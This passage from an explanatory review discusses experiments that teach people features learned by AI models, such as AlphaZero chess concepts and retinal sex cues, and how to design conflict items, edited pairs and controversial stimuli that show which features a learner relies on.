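Most of the vectors were of little use for teaching, so Schut and colleagues tested them on a student network before involving people. The student was an earlier training version of AlphaZero that could already play chess. For each concept, they picked the latest version that chose the same top move as the finished network, the teacher, on fewer than 20% of the prototypes. They trained the student to match the teacher's probabilities for every move on some of the prototypes, then tested it on others it hadn't seen. The test score was how often the student's top move matched the teacher's,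 which is label agreement with top moves as the labels.

Students would probably improve somewhat after any lesson from a stronger player, so the researchers trained a control group on random positions from AlphaZero's games. Students who trained on a concept's prototypes improved much more than the control group on new prototypes of that concept. After 50 passes through a small set of prototypes, they reached a level that took AlphaZero 10,000 to 250,000 further training steps of self-play.

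But the students trained on prototypes also improved more on random positions than the students trained on random positions did, so the prototypes may simply have been better training for chess in general. To test whether a student had learned a specific concept, the researchers could train it on one concept's prototypes and test it on another's. If it improved equally on both, it probably learned something more general about AlphaZero's play.

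The test on student networks eliminated 97.6% of the candidate concepts, and a novelty check removed 27.1% of the rest, leaving about 17 of every 1,000. For the novelty check, the researchers tried to rebuild each concept's vector from the main patterns of network activity in AlphaZero's games, and again from the main patterns in grandmasters' games. They kept a concept only if AlphaZero's patterns always gave the better match. This should favour concepts that people don't already have. People may also be most likely to learn a familiar substitute for these concepts.

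### What the grandmasters learned

Each of the four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, worked on three or four concepts. They solved about four puzzles per concept, then studied AlphaZero's preferred lines for the same puzzles, and finally solved new puzzles for the same concepts. Nobody told them which concept a puzzle belonged to. The researchers decided at random which puzzles to use before and after the lesson. These were the numbers of puzzles on which each player chose AlphaZero's move:

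| Grandmaster | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| Total | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

The players improved on eight of the 13 concepts, did equally well on three and got worse on two. Individual scores are very uncertain. If a player had a constant 25% chance of solving each puzzle, their scores on two sets of 12 would typically differ by about two puzzles, so only the first grandmaster's gain is large compared with the differences expected by chance.

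Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept with a standard error of 0.12, which looks too small. Scores changed by whole numbers, rising on eight concepts, falling on two and staying the same on three. With an average of 0.85, the ordinary standard error must be at least about 0.32, so the average gain is at most 2.7 standard errors above zero rather than seven. This is still some evidence of improvement, but the calculation treats the concepts as independent, although only four people took part.

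If the improvement is real, the results can't show whether it came from the lesson or from practice, because all four players received the lesson. The players spent a long time on these puzzles and may have got used to them. To test this, a comparison group could solve both sets of puzzles without seeing AlphaZero's lines in between. If that group improved as much, the lines would not be responsible.

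The players may also have learned to distrust their first idea. Schut and colleagues mention that the lesson could have prompted players to look for complex and counterintuitive moves in general. They consider experienced players less susceptible to this, because such players look for unusual ideas anyway. But the habit would help on these puzzles, because the researchers chose positions where a slightly weaker AlphaZero preferred a different move, and they required a much weaker version to miss most of the answers.

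Suppose AlphaZero's move is a player's first choice in 25% of the puzzles and her second choice in 50%. If she started playing her second choice every time, her score would rise from 25% to 50% without her learning any concept. To test for this, the researchers could include positions where the obvious move is also AlphaZero's move. A player who had learned to avoid obvious moves would do worse on them, while one who had learned when a particular plan works would not.

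Alternatively, the players may have learned about AlphaZero's style but not about individual concepts. Each grandmaster saw a different set of concepts, so the researchers could have tested each player on concepts that another had studied. Improvement on those puzzles too would suggest that the players had learned something general. This test would have required many more puzzles, and the grandmasters had little time, so Schut and colleagues chose to cover more concepts instead.

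The players could also have learned a real pattern that differs from AlphaZero's. In one puzzle, AlphaZero uses a bishop to provoke a pawn move that weakens the black king, and can later sacrifice its queen. The grandmaster had moved the bishop straight to its eventual square, which gives Black no reason to move the pawn. According to the researchers' analysis, the sacrifice works once the pawn has moved, but White would be lost if it hadn't. A player could learn either "be willing to sacrifice the queen" or "weaken the king before sacrificing" from this puzzle.

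Two positions that differ only in where that pawn stands would show which rule a player had learned. A player who had learned only to be bold with the queen would sacrifice it in both, while a player who had understood the weakness would sacrifice it in only one. The final test had no positions in which a similar plan would be a mistake. All of its puzzles were prototypes of the concepts in the lesson, so AlphaZero's move always followed the plan the player was supposed to have learned.

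The players' comments provide some evidence about their reasoning that the scores don't. One grandmaster explained that a quiet queen move stops a knight from advancing, protects a pawn and prepares a later pawn break. But he had already seen AlphaZero's line, so his explanation shows only that he could make sense of the move, not that he would look for the same things in a new position. Schut and colleagues also say that it may be unclear what two puzzles for the same concept have in common. Without a reliable description of the concept, it is hard to judge from a player's explanation whether he has learned it.

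### Telling sex from the retina

Eye doctors have also tried to learn to tell a patient's sex from a photograph of the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye. Networks could already do this, but doctors had not known how. Delavari, Ozturan and colleagues (2023), in *Artificial intelligence, explainability, and the scientific method*, trained a network on the task, studied visualisations of what it responded to, and used them to form hypotheses about how men's and women's retinas differ.

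They later trained 26 ophthalmologists to recognise the new features. Before training, the ophthalmologists did no better than chance, or than 31 people without their expertise. Afterwards, their performance rose significantly, with an effect size (d) of 2.63, which usually means that the average score rose by 2.63 standard deviations. If the scores follow a bell curve, an average ophthalmologist after training would do better than more than 99% of ophthalmologists before it.

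Prior knowledge is therefore unlikely to explain the doctors' success. But the doctors learned the features from the researchers, who looked at the visualisations and decided what the network might be using. A feature the researchers proposed could differ between men and women, and so help doctors tell them apart, even if the network made little use of it.

These photographs contain other features that people could plausibly use instead of the network's. *Three-year changes in sex judgment using color fundus parameters in elementary school students* describes earlier work by the same group, which combined measurements such as colour, the shape of the optic disc (where the optic nerve leaves the eye) and the paths of blood vessels. In young adults, the combined measurements distinguished men from women with a score of 0.78, where 0.5 is chance. Networks have reached 0.93 and 0.97 on other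 collections of photographs.

If the combined measurements follow bell curves of equal width for men and women, a score of 0.78 corresponds to about 71% accuracy with equal numbers of each. A doctor who learned to judge these properties by eye could therefore improve from guessing to about that accuracy, without learning whatever else allows a network to do better.

Different networks may also use different features. *Comparing code-free and bespoke deep learning approaches in ophthalmology* reviews two networks that predict sex. The region around the fovea, the centre of sharp vision, was important for the network by Korot and colleagues, while features of the optic disc were important for the one by Munk and colleagues. Korot's network was 86.5% accurate on photographs from the collection it had learned from but 78.6% accurate on photographs from elsewhere, so some of the features it used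 may have been specific to that collection. *AI-Assisted identification of sex-specific patterns in diabetic retinopathy using retinal fundus images* raises the possibility that the retinas of people with diabetic eye disease contain signs of sex that healthy eyes lack.

Researchers could compare a doctor and a network on retinal photographs that differ only in one of these features, such as the shape of the optic disc.

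### The four questions answered

| Experiment | Labels taught | How examples were chosen or prepared | Test items | Could an item separate the model's feature from a substitute? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Johns and colleagues | Reference labels | A program picked the picture that should most reduce the learner's errors | Random new pictures from the same collections | Not by design, though the leaves exposed people who had learned only one species |
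| Talbot and colleagues | Reference labels | A network picked easy pictures and exaggerated them, then gradually stopped | Random new, unaltered pictures from the same collections | No |
| Schut and colleagues, student networks | AlphaZero's move probabilities | Prototypes of one concept, or random positions as a control | New prototypes of the same concept, and random positions | No, and a general improvement could also explain the gains |
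| Schut and colleagues, grandmasters | AlphaZero's moves, with the lines that followed | Prototypes of three or four concepts | New prototypes of the same concepts | No, though the players' comments give some evidence about their reasoning |
| Delavari and colleagues | Patients' sex | Training on features that researchers had identified with a network's help | Telling sex from retinal photographs | Not from the rise in overall performance |

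## How are test items built to show which feature a learner uses?

To distinguish a learner who relies on cap colour from one who relies on gill spacing, testers have to find or make conflict items, in which the two features indicate different labels, such as photographs of mushrooms with red caps and wide gills. They also have to make sure that no third cue is correlated with either feature.

### From a list of cues to a test

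Testers first list the cues a learner might use, such as cap colour, gill spacing, cap size and the moss in the background. Asking a few pilot learners which cues they used is an easy way to find more.

They then measure how strongly each cue correlates with the classifier's labels in the lesson and with the other cues. Cap colour matched the label on 96 of the 100 photographs, a correlation of 0.92. Suppose moss appears behind 45 of the 50 mushrooms in A and 5 of the 50 in B. Moss would then match the label on 90 photographs, a correlation of 0.8, so it stays on the list. A cue that matched on only 52 photographs couldn't explain high agreement by itself.

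The better way to find out which cues the classifier uses is to change one feature at a time and run it again. Suppose testers edit ten photographs from A and ten from B. Repainting the caps changes none of the 20 labels, erasing or adding moss changes none, and altering the gill spacing changes all 20. The classifier's reliance is then 0 on colour, 0 on moss and 1 on spacing. As a control, the testers can repaint some caps in their original colour to check whether editing alone affects the labels. Correlations don't show which cues the classifier uses. Heatmaps, which mark the parts of a picture that seem to matter most to a network, are not a safe guide either. In their 2023 review, Wichmann and Geirhos judged that such methods did not yet sufficiently explain what networks had learned.

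Testers need to edit photographs from both categories. Suppose a classifier labels a mushroom A if it has a red cap or crowded gills, and B otherwise. Changing one feature of a red mushroom with crowded gills would leave the label at A, so testers who edited only typical A photographs would wrongly conclude that neither feature mattered. Making the cap red or the gills crowded on a brown mushroom with wide gills would change its label from B to A.

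The testers then assemble the items by crossing the cues, so that, for example, half of the mushrooms with red caps and wide gills have moss behind them and half don't. They also run the classifier on every finished item, because they need its actual labels to score the learner and it may respond unexpectedly to unusual photographs.

The learner gets no feedback during the test. If the testers told her that a red mushroom with wide gills was a B, they would teach her to stop using colour. They also score each learner separately, because opposite strategies can cancel out in an average.

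### What each kind of item shows

Conflict items, like the pictures that combine one object's shape with another's texture, show which of two cues a learner follows when they disagree. Testers need both versions of the conflict. Suppose a learner calls a mushroom A only if it has a red cap and crowded gills. She will call every conflict item B, because each has only one of those features. If the testers used only brown mushrooms with crowded gills, she would seem to go purely by colour. If they also used red mushrooms with widely spaced gills, five of each kind, her answers would match colour on five items and gill spacing on the other five. That would look like guessing until the testers noticed that she answered B every time.

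A conflict item doesn't show whether the learner knows anything about the cue she didn't follow, but a single-cue item can. A photograph taken from above hides the gills, and one from below hides the top of the cap. When Clement used slides with a single feature, he let students press a third button if they were unsure or thought either label would be right, so they didn't have to guess.

Items that combine features and items that show only one can give different results for the same person. In *Now you know it, now you don't*, Conaway and Kurtz (2014) used reference labels to teach students to sort house-like figures. Door position and roof slope each predicted the category perfectly. The students then labelled, without feedback, 64 figures that combined every door with every roof, followed by 16 that showed only a door or only a roof. Of the 69 students in the analysis, 34 sorted the combined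 figures by the roof, 24 by the door and 11 by both.

The 58 students who had relied on one feature also did better than chance on the other when they saw it alone, and some made no mistakes with it. Thirteen of the 58 did better on the feature they had not used than on the one they had. A tester using only single-cue items would have overestimated how many students relied on both features, and a tester using only combined figures would have underestimated how many knew both.

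Minimally edited pairs measure reliance more directly. Each pair consists of two versions of one photograph that differ in a single feature, and the tester counts how often the learner's label changes. Slips distort this count. If a learner slips on 10% of photographs, she will give different labels to 18% of pairs (2 × 0.9 × 0.1) even if she ignores the feature that changed, and to only 82% if she uses only that feature. The tester can measure how often her labels change without an edit by showing some unedited photographs twice.

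A learner who sees the two versions of a photograph side by side can guess which feature the testers are studying, so the testers should show other photographs in between. An edit can also change more than the testers intended. For example, repainting a cap in a paler colour may make the gills beneath it stand out.

Testers can also remove the correlation from a whole set of new photographs by including equal numbers of all four combinations of colour and spacing. Agreement between the colour learner and the classifier then falls from 96% to about 50%. Because the cues are uncorrelated, testers can estimate the weight she gives each much more precisely than from the original photographs. But colour and spacing still agree on half of the items, so a set of 20 contains only ten conflicts. Cues that nobody measured may still be correlated.

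Photographs from a new setting, such as a different wood, need no editing and may break correlations that nobody thought to list. But if a learner's agreement drops there, the testers can't tell which difference caused it, because many things have changed at once. If agreement stays high, it may be because red caps go with crowded gills in that wood too.

A small mushroom test could use 40 photographs, ten of each of four kinds. The table gives the expected number of answers that match the label the gills indicate, or the label the cap indicates when the gills are out of view. It assumes that learners slip on 10% of items and guess when they see no cue they know.

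| Photographs | Goes by colour and knows nothing else | Goes by gill spacing and knows nothing else | Knows both but prefers colour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both cues, as in the lesson | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| Conflict | 1 | 9 | 1 |
| Cap only | 9 | 5 | 9 |
| Gills only | 5 | 9 | 9 |

### Scoring one learner

Suppose a learner follows colour on eight of the ten conflict items. If she goes by colour and slips on 10% of items, the probability of her exact series of answers is 0.9⁸ × 0.1². If she goes by gill spacing and slips equally often, it is 0.1⁸ × 0.9². The ratio between the two is

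(0.9⁸ × 0.1²) / (0.1⁸ × 0.9²) = 9⁶ = 531,441

Her answers are therefore about 531,000 times as likely if she goes by colour. This figure depends heavily on the assumed rate of slips. It falls to 4⁶, or 4,096, at a rate of 20%, which still strongly favours colour, and rises to 19⁶, or about 47 million, at 5%.

But this calculation compares only two explanations, and neither may be right. Here is how some others compare with colour and 10% slips:

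| Explanation | Likelihood of her answers, relative to colour |
|---|---|
| Follows colour on a random 80% of items and gills on the rest, without slips | 1.56 |
| Goes by colour, with 10% slips | 1 |
| Goes by moss, with 10% slips, if moss always goes with red caps in the test | 1 |
| Guesses | 0.23 |
| Goes by gill spacing, with 10% slips | 0.000002 |

So the evidence favours colour over guessing by only about 4 to 1, and it fits a learner who switches between cues slightly better than one who always uses colour. Conflict items alone can't distinguish this switcher from someone who always goes by colour but slips 20% of the time. Photographs on which the cues agree can, because on 40 of them the careless learner would make about eight mistakes and the switcher none. With only ten, the careless learner would have a 38% chance of getting at least nine right.

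If the two items on which she followed the gills had dull caps and very widely or closely spaced gills, she may be combining the cues and giving colour more weight. Another possibility is that she is using a simple rule and remembering occasional exceptions to it, as *Rule-Plus-Exception Model of Classification Learning* (Nosofsky, Palmeri and McKinley, 1994) proposes people do. A learner who remembers a small red mushroom that was a B might extend the exception to other small red mushrooms in the test.

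If both of these answers came at the very end, she may have changed her strategy, since two exceptions would fall in the last two places by chance in only one test in 45. Analyses usually assume that a person uses one strategy throughout the trials being analysed, and *Trial by trial identification of categorization strategy using iterative decision bound modeling* describes this assumption as a serious limitation. In *Are there representational shifts during category learning?* (2002), people first sorted new items by single features, but their patterns of answers changed systematically with experience. So the same person could appear to use different features after 50 examples than after 500.

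Test items can separate moss from colour if the two cues sometimes point to different labels. Suppose they do so on five of the ten conflict items, and a learner follows colour on four of these. If each answer counts 9 to 1 in favour of the cue it matches, the five answers together favour colour over moss by 9³, or 729 to 1. This calculation can't be done for a cue that nobody listed, such as the shape of the stem. If stem shape happened to go with colour in the test photographs, a learner who relied on it would give the same answers as one who relied on colour.

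### When the average describes nobody

In the model by Nosofsky and colleagues, chance affects which rules people form and which exceptions they remember, so people can learn different things from the same lesson. Their average answer then mixes different strategies and may not match any individual's.

In *Generalizations by Rule Models and Exemplar Models of Category Learning* (Palmeri and Nosofsky, 1993), 227 students learned from reference labels which of two planets a rocket ship came from. The ships had two versions each of wings, nose, porthole and tail. No single feature sorted all nine training ships correctly, but two of the features each gave the right label for seven ships. The students then labelled seven new ships without feedback.

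There are 2⁷, or 128, ways to label seven ships, but only 31 appeared. Two of the three commonest patterns were exactly what students would produce by using one of the two good features, called 1 and 3 here, although the physical feature in each role varied between students. The third fitted students who compared each new ship with the ones they remembered. The simple rules give opposite labels for four of the new ships:

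| New ship | Label by feature 1 | Label by feature 3 | Average share of A answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| T1 | A | B | 59% |
| T2 | A | B | 37% |
| T4 | B | A | 35% |
| T6 | B | A | 58% |

The averages, which come from the better half of the learners, could equally reflect weak preferences across the group or learners who are each quite sure of their answers but disagree with each other.

Palmeri and Nosofsky also found that averages were a poor way to choose between theories. A model based on rules and exceptions accounted for 99.1% of the variance in the average answers, and a model based on similarity to remembered examples accounted for 98.6%. When they looked at how often each individual pattern occurred, the figures fell to 68% and 51%. The first model greatly underestimated how many students would produce the similarity pattern, and the second greatly underestimated both single-feature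 patterns.

### Missing items and missing rules

Scoring people individually doesn't help much if the test contains few diagnostic items or the testers consider too few rules. *Identifying Strategy Use in Category Learning Tasks* (Donkin, Newell and colleagues, 2014) showed both problems in a task that researchers had often used to compare patients with healthy people.

Sixty-two students sorted lines of varying length and tilt into four categories. The best strategy was to judge length and tilt together, which the researchers call information integration. But a student could do nearly as well with separate rules, calling short lines A, long lines C, steep lines B and flat lines D. These strategies give different answers mainly for lines that are extreme in both length and tilt, such as short, steep ones, and the training set contained very few. So after 400 training trials with reference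 labels, Donkin and colleagues added 125 new lines from the corners and centre of the range.

They compared each student's answers with 14 versions of the separate-rules strategy, 12 versions of integration and one model of guessing. Earlier studies had typically used only two rule-based models and one integration model. The number of students who fitted a rule-based model best depended on both choices:

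| Lines in the analysis | Two usual rule-based models | All 14 rule-based models |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar lines only | 9 of 62 | 13 of 62 |
| Familiar and new lines | 5 of 62 | 21 of 62 |

When the only candidate rules were the two usual ones, adding the diagnostic lines lowered the number of people identified as rule users. Better items can't identify the right rule if it isn't among the candidates. Accuracy on the familiar lines didn't clearly separate the two groups either. Students whose answers best fit integration averaged 79% and those whose answers best fit rules averaged 76%, too small a difference to be conclusive.

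Donkin and colleagues also object to simply counting which model fits each person best, because the winner may be barely ahead. They scored each model by the Bayesian information criterion:

BIC = k·ln(N) − 2·ln(L)

Here L is the likelihood of the person's answers under the model, N is the number of answers and k is the number of adjustable parameters. Lower scores are better. A difference of 1 point favours the better model by e^0.5, or about 1.6 to 1, while a difference of 10 points favours it by e^5, or about 148 to 1.

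Donkin and colleagues counted a strategy as clearly identified only if its probability was above 90%. By this standard, 30 of the 62 students (48%) used integration, 18 used rules and 14 had no clearly identified strategy. They say that the usual approach would have classified 55 students (89%) as integrators, but they also report nine rule users for that analysis, which leaves at most 53 integrators (85%).

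The new figures are not final either, because a different criterion, which penalises extra parameters less, gave 34 rule users and 18 integrators. To check whether their method was biased towards rules, the researchers simulated 62 people who used integration. A rule did not fit any of them better than integration did, so the method probably did not mistake many real integrators for rule users.

### Asking learners to change the classifier's label

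A learner can alter an item herself instead of labelling items that testers have altered. Testers could give the woman a photograph that the classifier labels A and ask her to turn it into a B. If she repaints the cap, the classifier still labels the photograph A, but her edit shows what she thinks the classifier uses.

Arora, Pruthi and colleagues (2021), in *Explain, Edit, and Understand*, used this kind of test with hotel reviews. They trained two models to distinguish genuine reviews from fake ones: a simple model that adds up a weight for each word, and BERT, a neural language model. The models classified 88% and 90% of reviews correctly, while people managed about 60%. The 173 participants saw the models' own labels.

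Each person worked on 20 training reviews and 10 test reviews, with a test review after every two training reviews. They guessed the model's label, then had three minutes to edit the review so that the model became less confident or changed its label. They could replace "My husband and I" with "We", for example, but they couldn't change what the review said about the stay. The model's label and confidence updated as they worked.

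Groups of about 25 people received different kinds of help during training, but none in the test. Some saw highlighted words that one of two standard explanation methods, LIME and integrated gradients, had picked out as important. For others, the researchers trained a simple word-weighting model to imitate BERT, and highlighted words according to its weights. One group also saw a list of the 40 words with the largest weights. These were the results for BERT:

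| Help during training | Correct guesses of BERT's label | Test reviews on which people changed the label |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57% | 12.4% |
| LIME highlights | 56% | 7.7% |
| Integrated-gradients highlights | 57% | 13.6% |
| Highlights from the imitating model | 61% | 21.3% |
| The same highlights and the word list | 56% | 31.6% |

Only the group with the word list changed significantly more labels in the test than the group without help. It was no better at guessing labels, so a test of label agreement would have missed what the group had learned. Arora and colleagues suggest that people may know a few words that influence a model without understanding how all the words in a review combine.

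People still saw the model's live feedback during the test, so they could find a successful edit by trial and error, and they made 7.5 edits per review on average. Every group had the same feedback, so trial and error can't easily explain the advantage of the group with the word list. But it does make a changed label weak evidence of what any one person knew beforehand. To test prior knowledge, the mushroom testers could allow a single edit and reveal the classifier's new label only after the whole test.

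The researchers had also given these people a list of the important words, so they didn't discover those words from the labels alone. An editing test shows what someone knows about the classifier, which may differ from how she labels items herself. The woman could know that the classifier responds to gill spacing and still label by cap colour because caps are easier to see.

Testers can alter the input themselves and ask learners only to predict the model's label. Arora and colleagues describe an earlier experiment by Hase and Bansal in which people saw a model's label for the original input, along with an explanation, and then guessed its label for an altered version. Every learner judges the same changes, but the test doesn't show which changes a learner would have thought of herself.

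### What people report and where they look

Asking learners which features they used is the simplest method, but Clement considered a questionnaire weaker evidence than single-feature slides because people have to reconstruct the features from memory. They may also mention a feature they noticed but didn't use, or lack the words for the one they did use.

In *Individual and age differences in block by block dynamics*, people reported their strategies after each block of training and again for the training as a whole. Their reports from the last block predicted how they sorted ambiguous new objects better than their overall reports did. People also changed strategies more often than earlier research had suggested, so an overall report may mix several strategies.

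Even so, a verbal report can reveal a cue the testers never listed. If a learner says she went by the shape of the stem, the testers can build conflict items for stem shape. Asking after the main test is better, since the question may prompt her to consider features she had been ignoring.

Eye tracking doesn't depend on memory or vocabulary, but it shows only where a person looks. She might look at the gills, fail to see a pattern and answer by colour. She might also take in the colour of a large cap without looking straight at it. And if she looks at the gills, eye tracking can't show whether she is using their spacing or their colour. It can give stronger evidence that she isn't using a feature. If the photographs are so large that she has to look at the gills to judge their spacing, and she never does, she can't be using the spacing.

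People can also attend to a feature without gaining useful knowledge from it. When Malhotra and colleagues highlighted the coloured patch that predicted the category, people still scored at chance. In the hotel experiment, Arora and colleagues recorded which words people edited. When LIME produced the highlights, 67% of first substitutions fell on the most highlighted fifth of the words, a higher share than with any other highlights in the comparison. Yet these people were no better than the group without help at changing BERT's label in the test.

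Testers can combine learners' answers with records of how they process information on each trial. *Strategy Inference and Switch Detection Method Generalizes to Category Learning* evaluates a method that does this and allows for changes of strategy. This can help separate strategies that produce the same labels, but testers still need a conflict item or an edited pair to show that a feature someone looked at affected her answer.

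### Could the test change the answers?

A mushroom with an unfamiliar combination of features might confuse people. If they guessed on conflict items, their answers would be weak evidence of how they label ordinary mushrooms. Donkin and colleagues could examine this because their task had four categories. Under the separate rules, a short, steep line could be an A or a B. Many rule users answered unpredictably on such lines, but they chose between A and B, whereas confused people should also have chosen C and D. A model in which people guess among all four categories on unfamiliar lines almost always did worse than the same model without guessing.

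With only two mushroom categories, testers can't tell from the choices alone whether a learner answers conflict items at random because the features conflict or because the items look unfamiliar. They can offer a "not sure" button, as Clement did, and include photographs that are odd in an irrelevant way, such as ordinary mushrooms lying on a plate. If a learner classifies those correctly but answers conflict items at random, the conflict is a better explanation than the unfamiliarity.

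The test may also teach people something, even without feedback. A learner who sees several red mushrooms with wide gills may realise that colour and gill spacing don't always go together, and start to wonder which one matters. Donkin and colleagues mixed the new lines with familiar ones that still had feedback, partly to keep people's strategies stable. Students' answers to familiar lines in the test matched their answers in the last training block 77% of the time, compared with 79% between the last two training blocks. This suggests that few changed strategy dramatically, although their accuracy on familiar lines fell from 83% to 78%.

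Conaway and Kurtz tested everyone on the combined figures before the single-feature ones, so the first test could have affected the second. But students probably didn't learn about their less-used feature from the first test. A student who sorted the 64 combined figures by the roof gave labels unrelated to the door, so her own answers couldn't have taught her what the door meant.

Testers in the mushroom example could put a few conflict items at the start and compare the answers with those to later ones. Each person answers the first conflict item before seeing any others, so the others can't affect that answer. One answer isn't enough to identify an individual's strategy, but the first answers from 50 learners give a fair estimate of how many rely on colour before the test influences their choices.

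### What a pass rules out

Suppose another learner gives the classifier's label on all ten conflict items. Someone who went by colour but slipped 10% of the time would do this once in ten billion tests, and someone who guessed would do it once in 1,024. Going by moss is also a very poor explanation for this result, because the testers varied moss independently of the other cues.

She may still use colour occasionally. A learner who follows colour on a quarter of conflict items has about a 6% chance of passing this test. The testers would need 29 conflict items, with no answers that follow colour, to be 95% confident that she follows it on fewer than 10% of such items.

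Passing a test is evidence only against rules that would have labeled its items differently. For example, crowded gills let less light through, so they may make the underside of a mushroom look darker. A learner who judges by darkness would pass every item in which darkness and spacing go together, including any in which the testers accidentally darkened the underside while editing the spacing. To rule out the use of darkness, the testers would need photographs with the same gill spacing under different lighting.

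## Can models generate the items on which hidden differences show?

Testers who build items by hand can separate gill spacing from darkness only if they think of darkness as a possible cue. An optimisation program can look for such items without a list of suspected cues. It needs two models, a score for how strongly they disagree about an image, and a way to change the image to raise that score. The goal is a controversial stimulus, an input to which two or more models give clearly different answers. Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte (2020) used this method in *Controversial stimuli* to find out which neural networks label images most as people do, though nobody in their experiments was learning from a model.

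### Searching for disagreement

Suppose models A and B both label ordinary handwritten digits almost perfectly, and the researchers want an image that A labels 7 and B labels 3. They score each image by

score = min{A(7), 1 − A(3), B(3), 1 − B(7)}

where A(7) is the probability that, according to A, the image contains a 7. The score is the smallest of the four numbers, so it is high only if all four are. On an ordinary 7, B(3) might be 0.01, which keeps the score at 0.01 or below. If A gives 0.9 to a 7 and 0.05 to a 3, while B gives 0.8 to a 3 and 0.1 to a 7, the score is 0.8. The terms with minus signs are there because these models could detect several digits in one image. If B gave 0.9 to both digits, it would not really disagree with A, and the last term would hold the score down to 0.1.

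The search starts from random noise. The program calculates how the score would change if each pixel became slightly lighter or darker, adjusts all the pixels a little to raise the score, and repeats until the score stops rising. One image took 373 steps. If the final score is below 0.85, the program tries again from new noise, up to five times. No step requires a list of cues or a reference label. When the two models disagree about an image, at least one of them must also disagree with whatever answer a person gives.

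Golan and colleagues compared nine models on handwritten digits. For each of the 36 pairs of models, they selected 20 controversial images. Thirty people then rated how likely each digit was to be present in these 720 images and in 100 ordinary digits, without feedback. The researchers correlated each model's probabilities with each person's ratings. These are the average correlations for five of the models:

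| Model | Errors on ordinary digits | Correlation with people, ordinary digits | Correlation with people, controversial images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small VGG, a standard network | 0.47% | 0.919 | 0.434 |
| Capsule Network, usual output | 0.24% | 0.921 | 0.439 |
| Capsule Network, labelling by reconstruction | 0.29% | 0.912 | 0.566 |
| A network trained to resist adversarial changes | 1.07% | 0.887 | 0.565 |
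| Analysis by Synthesis | 1.00% | 0.779 | 0.671 |

The two Capsule Network rows come from the same trained network. In the second, the network redraws the image as each of the ten digits, and the label depends on how closely each redrawing matches the original. Labeling images this way makes almost no difference on ordinary digits but a large difference on controversial images. Analysis by Synthesis also models what each digit looks like, and it predicted people's ratings best over all 820 images.

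Most of the models were hard to tell apart on ordinary digits because they rarely disagreed. Two networks with error rates of 0.24% and 0.47% can give different labels to at most 0.71% of digits, so a random sample of 100 will contain fewer than one disagreement on average. Seven of the nine models had correlations between 0.887 and 0.921 on ordinary digits, but between 0.434 and 0.566 on the controversial images. *Universally Controversial Stimuli Reveal Adversarial Robustness* (Skrill and Norman-Haignere, 2025) describes the same problem in research on hearing, where correlated features in the test sounds lead different models to similar predictions.

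The other two models came last on ordinary digits and first on controversial images, so the ranking depended on the items. The results also depended on the items in a second experiment, in which sixty people rated small photographs of animals and vehicles. The best of seven models overall was a hybrid that learns both to label images and estimate how probable an image is. On the controversial images alone, it was not significantly better than two adversarially trained networks, and on ordinary photographs a standard network did best. Controversial images magnify the differences between models, but they are a poor sample of the images on which people and models usually have to agree.

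### The same method with faces

*Distinguishing representational geometries with controversial stimuli* (Golan, Guo and colleagues, 2022) extended the method from labels to judgements of similarity. It compared six networks that had the same architecture but differed in their training. One was trained to classify objects, two to identify faces, two to compress and reconstruct images of faces, and one to infer the settings of the graphics program that had drawn a face (inverse rendering). In each of 12 trials, participants arranged six pairs of computer-generated faces from identical to maximally different.

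Ninety people took part, 30 for each of three sets of faces. The researchers paired the first set at random. They chose the second so that the pairs in each trial ranged evenly from no difference to a very large one. They optimised the third to tell the networks apart.

The program treats each network in turn as if it were the person making the judgements. A second copy of that network, trained from a different random start, should predict those judgements better than any of the other five networks. The set of faces scores −e^(−10d), where d is the copy's correlation with the judgements minus the highest correlation among the other five. The score is −0.007 when d is 0.5, −0.61 when d is 0.05, and −2.72 when d is −0.1. The program adjusts the faces to raise the average score over all six networks, and that average rises most when it fixes cases in which another network would be mistaken for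 the right one.

With the random and systematic pairs, no network predicted people's judgements significantly better than all the others. People judged the systematic pairs very consistently, but all six networks predicted those judgements almost as well as any model could. On the optimised pairs, the inverse-rendering network predicted judgements better than the other five, and again on a second optimised set. But it had an advantage, because it had learned from the same generator that produced the test faces.

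Guo, Schütt and colleagues (2026) followed this up in *Perceived face similarity reflects inverse-generative and naturalistic discriminative objectives*, with 864 people and three kinds of faces. For faces from the original generator, seen from the front, random pairs again failed to separate any two networks, while optimised pairs separated several. The inverse-rendering network was now among the best instead of clearly the best. On photorealistic faces, a network trained to identify people in photographs did best, and random pairs were enough to show it. For each kind of face, optimising the pairs mostly widened existing differences between networks, but which network did best depended on the kind of face. If all the images in a test of a mushroom learner came from one generator, the result could likewise depend on the choice of generator.

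### Putting a learner in place of one model

A program can calculate how a network's answer depends on each pixel, but it can't do that for a person. It could do it for a network that imitates her. The method would then have four steps:

1. Teach someone from the classifier's labels, then record her answers to many new images without feedback.
2. Train a second network to predict her answers, and check it on answers it has not seen.
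3. Generate images on which this network and the classifier confidently disagree.
4. Show her those images, mixed with ordinary ones and again without feedback.

No published study appears to have done this with people taught from a model's labels, so it remains a proposal.

Suppose the classifier responds to gill crowding and the imitating network to cap redness, and the two cues are correlated at 0.9. Raising the disagreement score would make the gills more crowded and the cap browner, or the reverse. This produces an item on which the cues conflict, even though nobody specified colour as a cue. The learner's answer to that item then tests the imitating network.

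Most conflicts among ordinary mushrooms are borderline, and clear ones like this would almost never turn up by chance. If both cues follow bell curves, only about one mushroom in seven million has gills at least one standard deviation more crowded than average and a cap at least one standard deviation less red than average.

The second step is the weakest. If colour and spacing always went together in the images the learner labelled, a network could predict all her answers from the gills even if she was using colour. It would then agree with the classifier, and the search would find nothing or only accidental differences between the two networks. The testers might wrongly conclude that she uses the gills. Networks also tend to learn some features over others. Malhotra and colleagues found people relying on shape where a network relied on another cue, so a network fitted to those people's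 answers might still pick up the wrong feature.

Testers could fit several networks to the same answers and generate images on which those networks disagree. The learner's answers to these images would show which networks to discard, and the testers could then refit the rest and repeat. They should also collect some answers to images in which the cues are less correlated, because fitting can't recover information that her answers don't contain.

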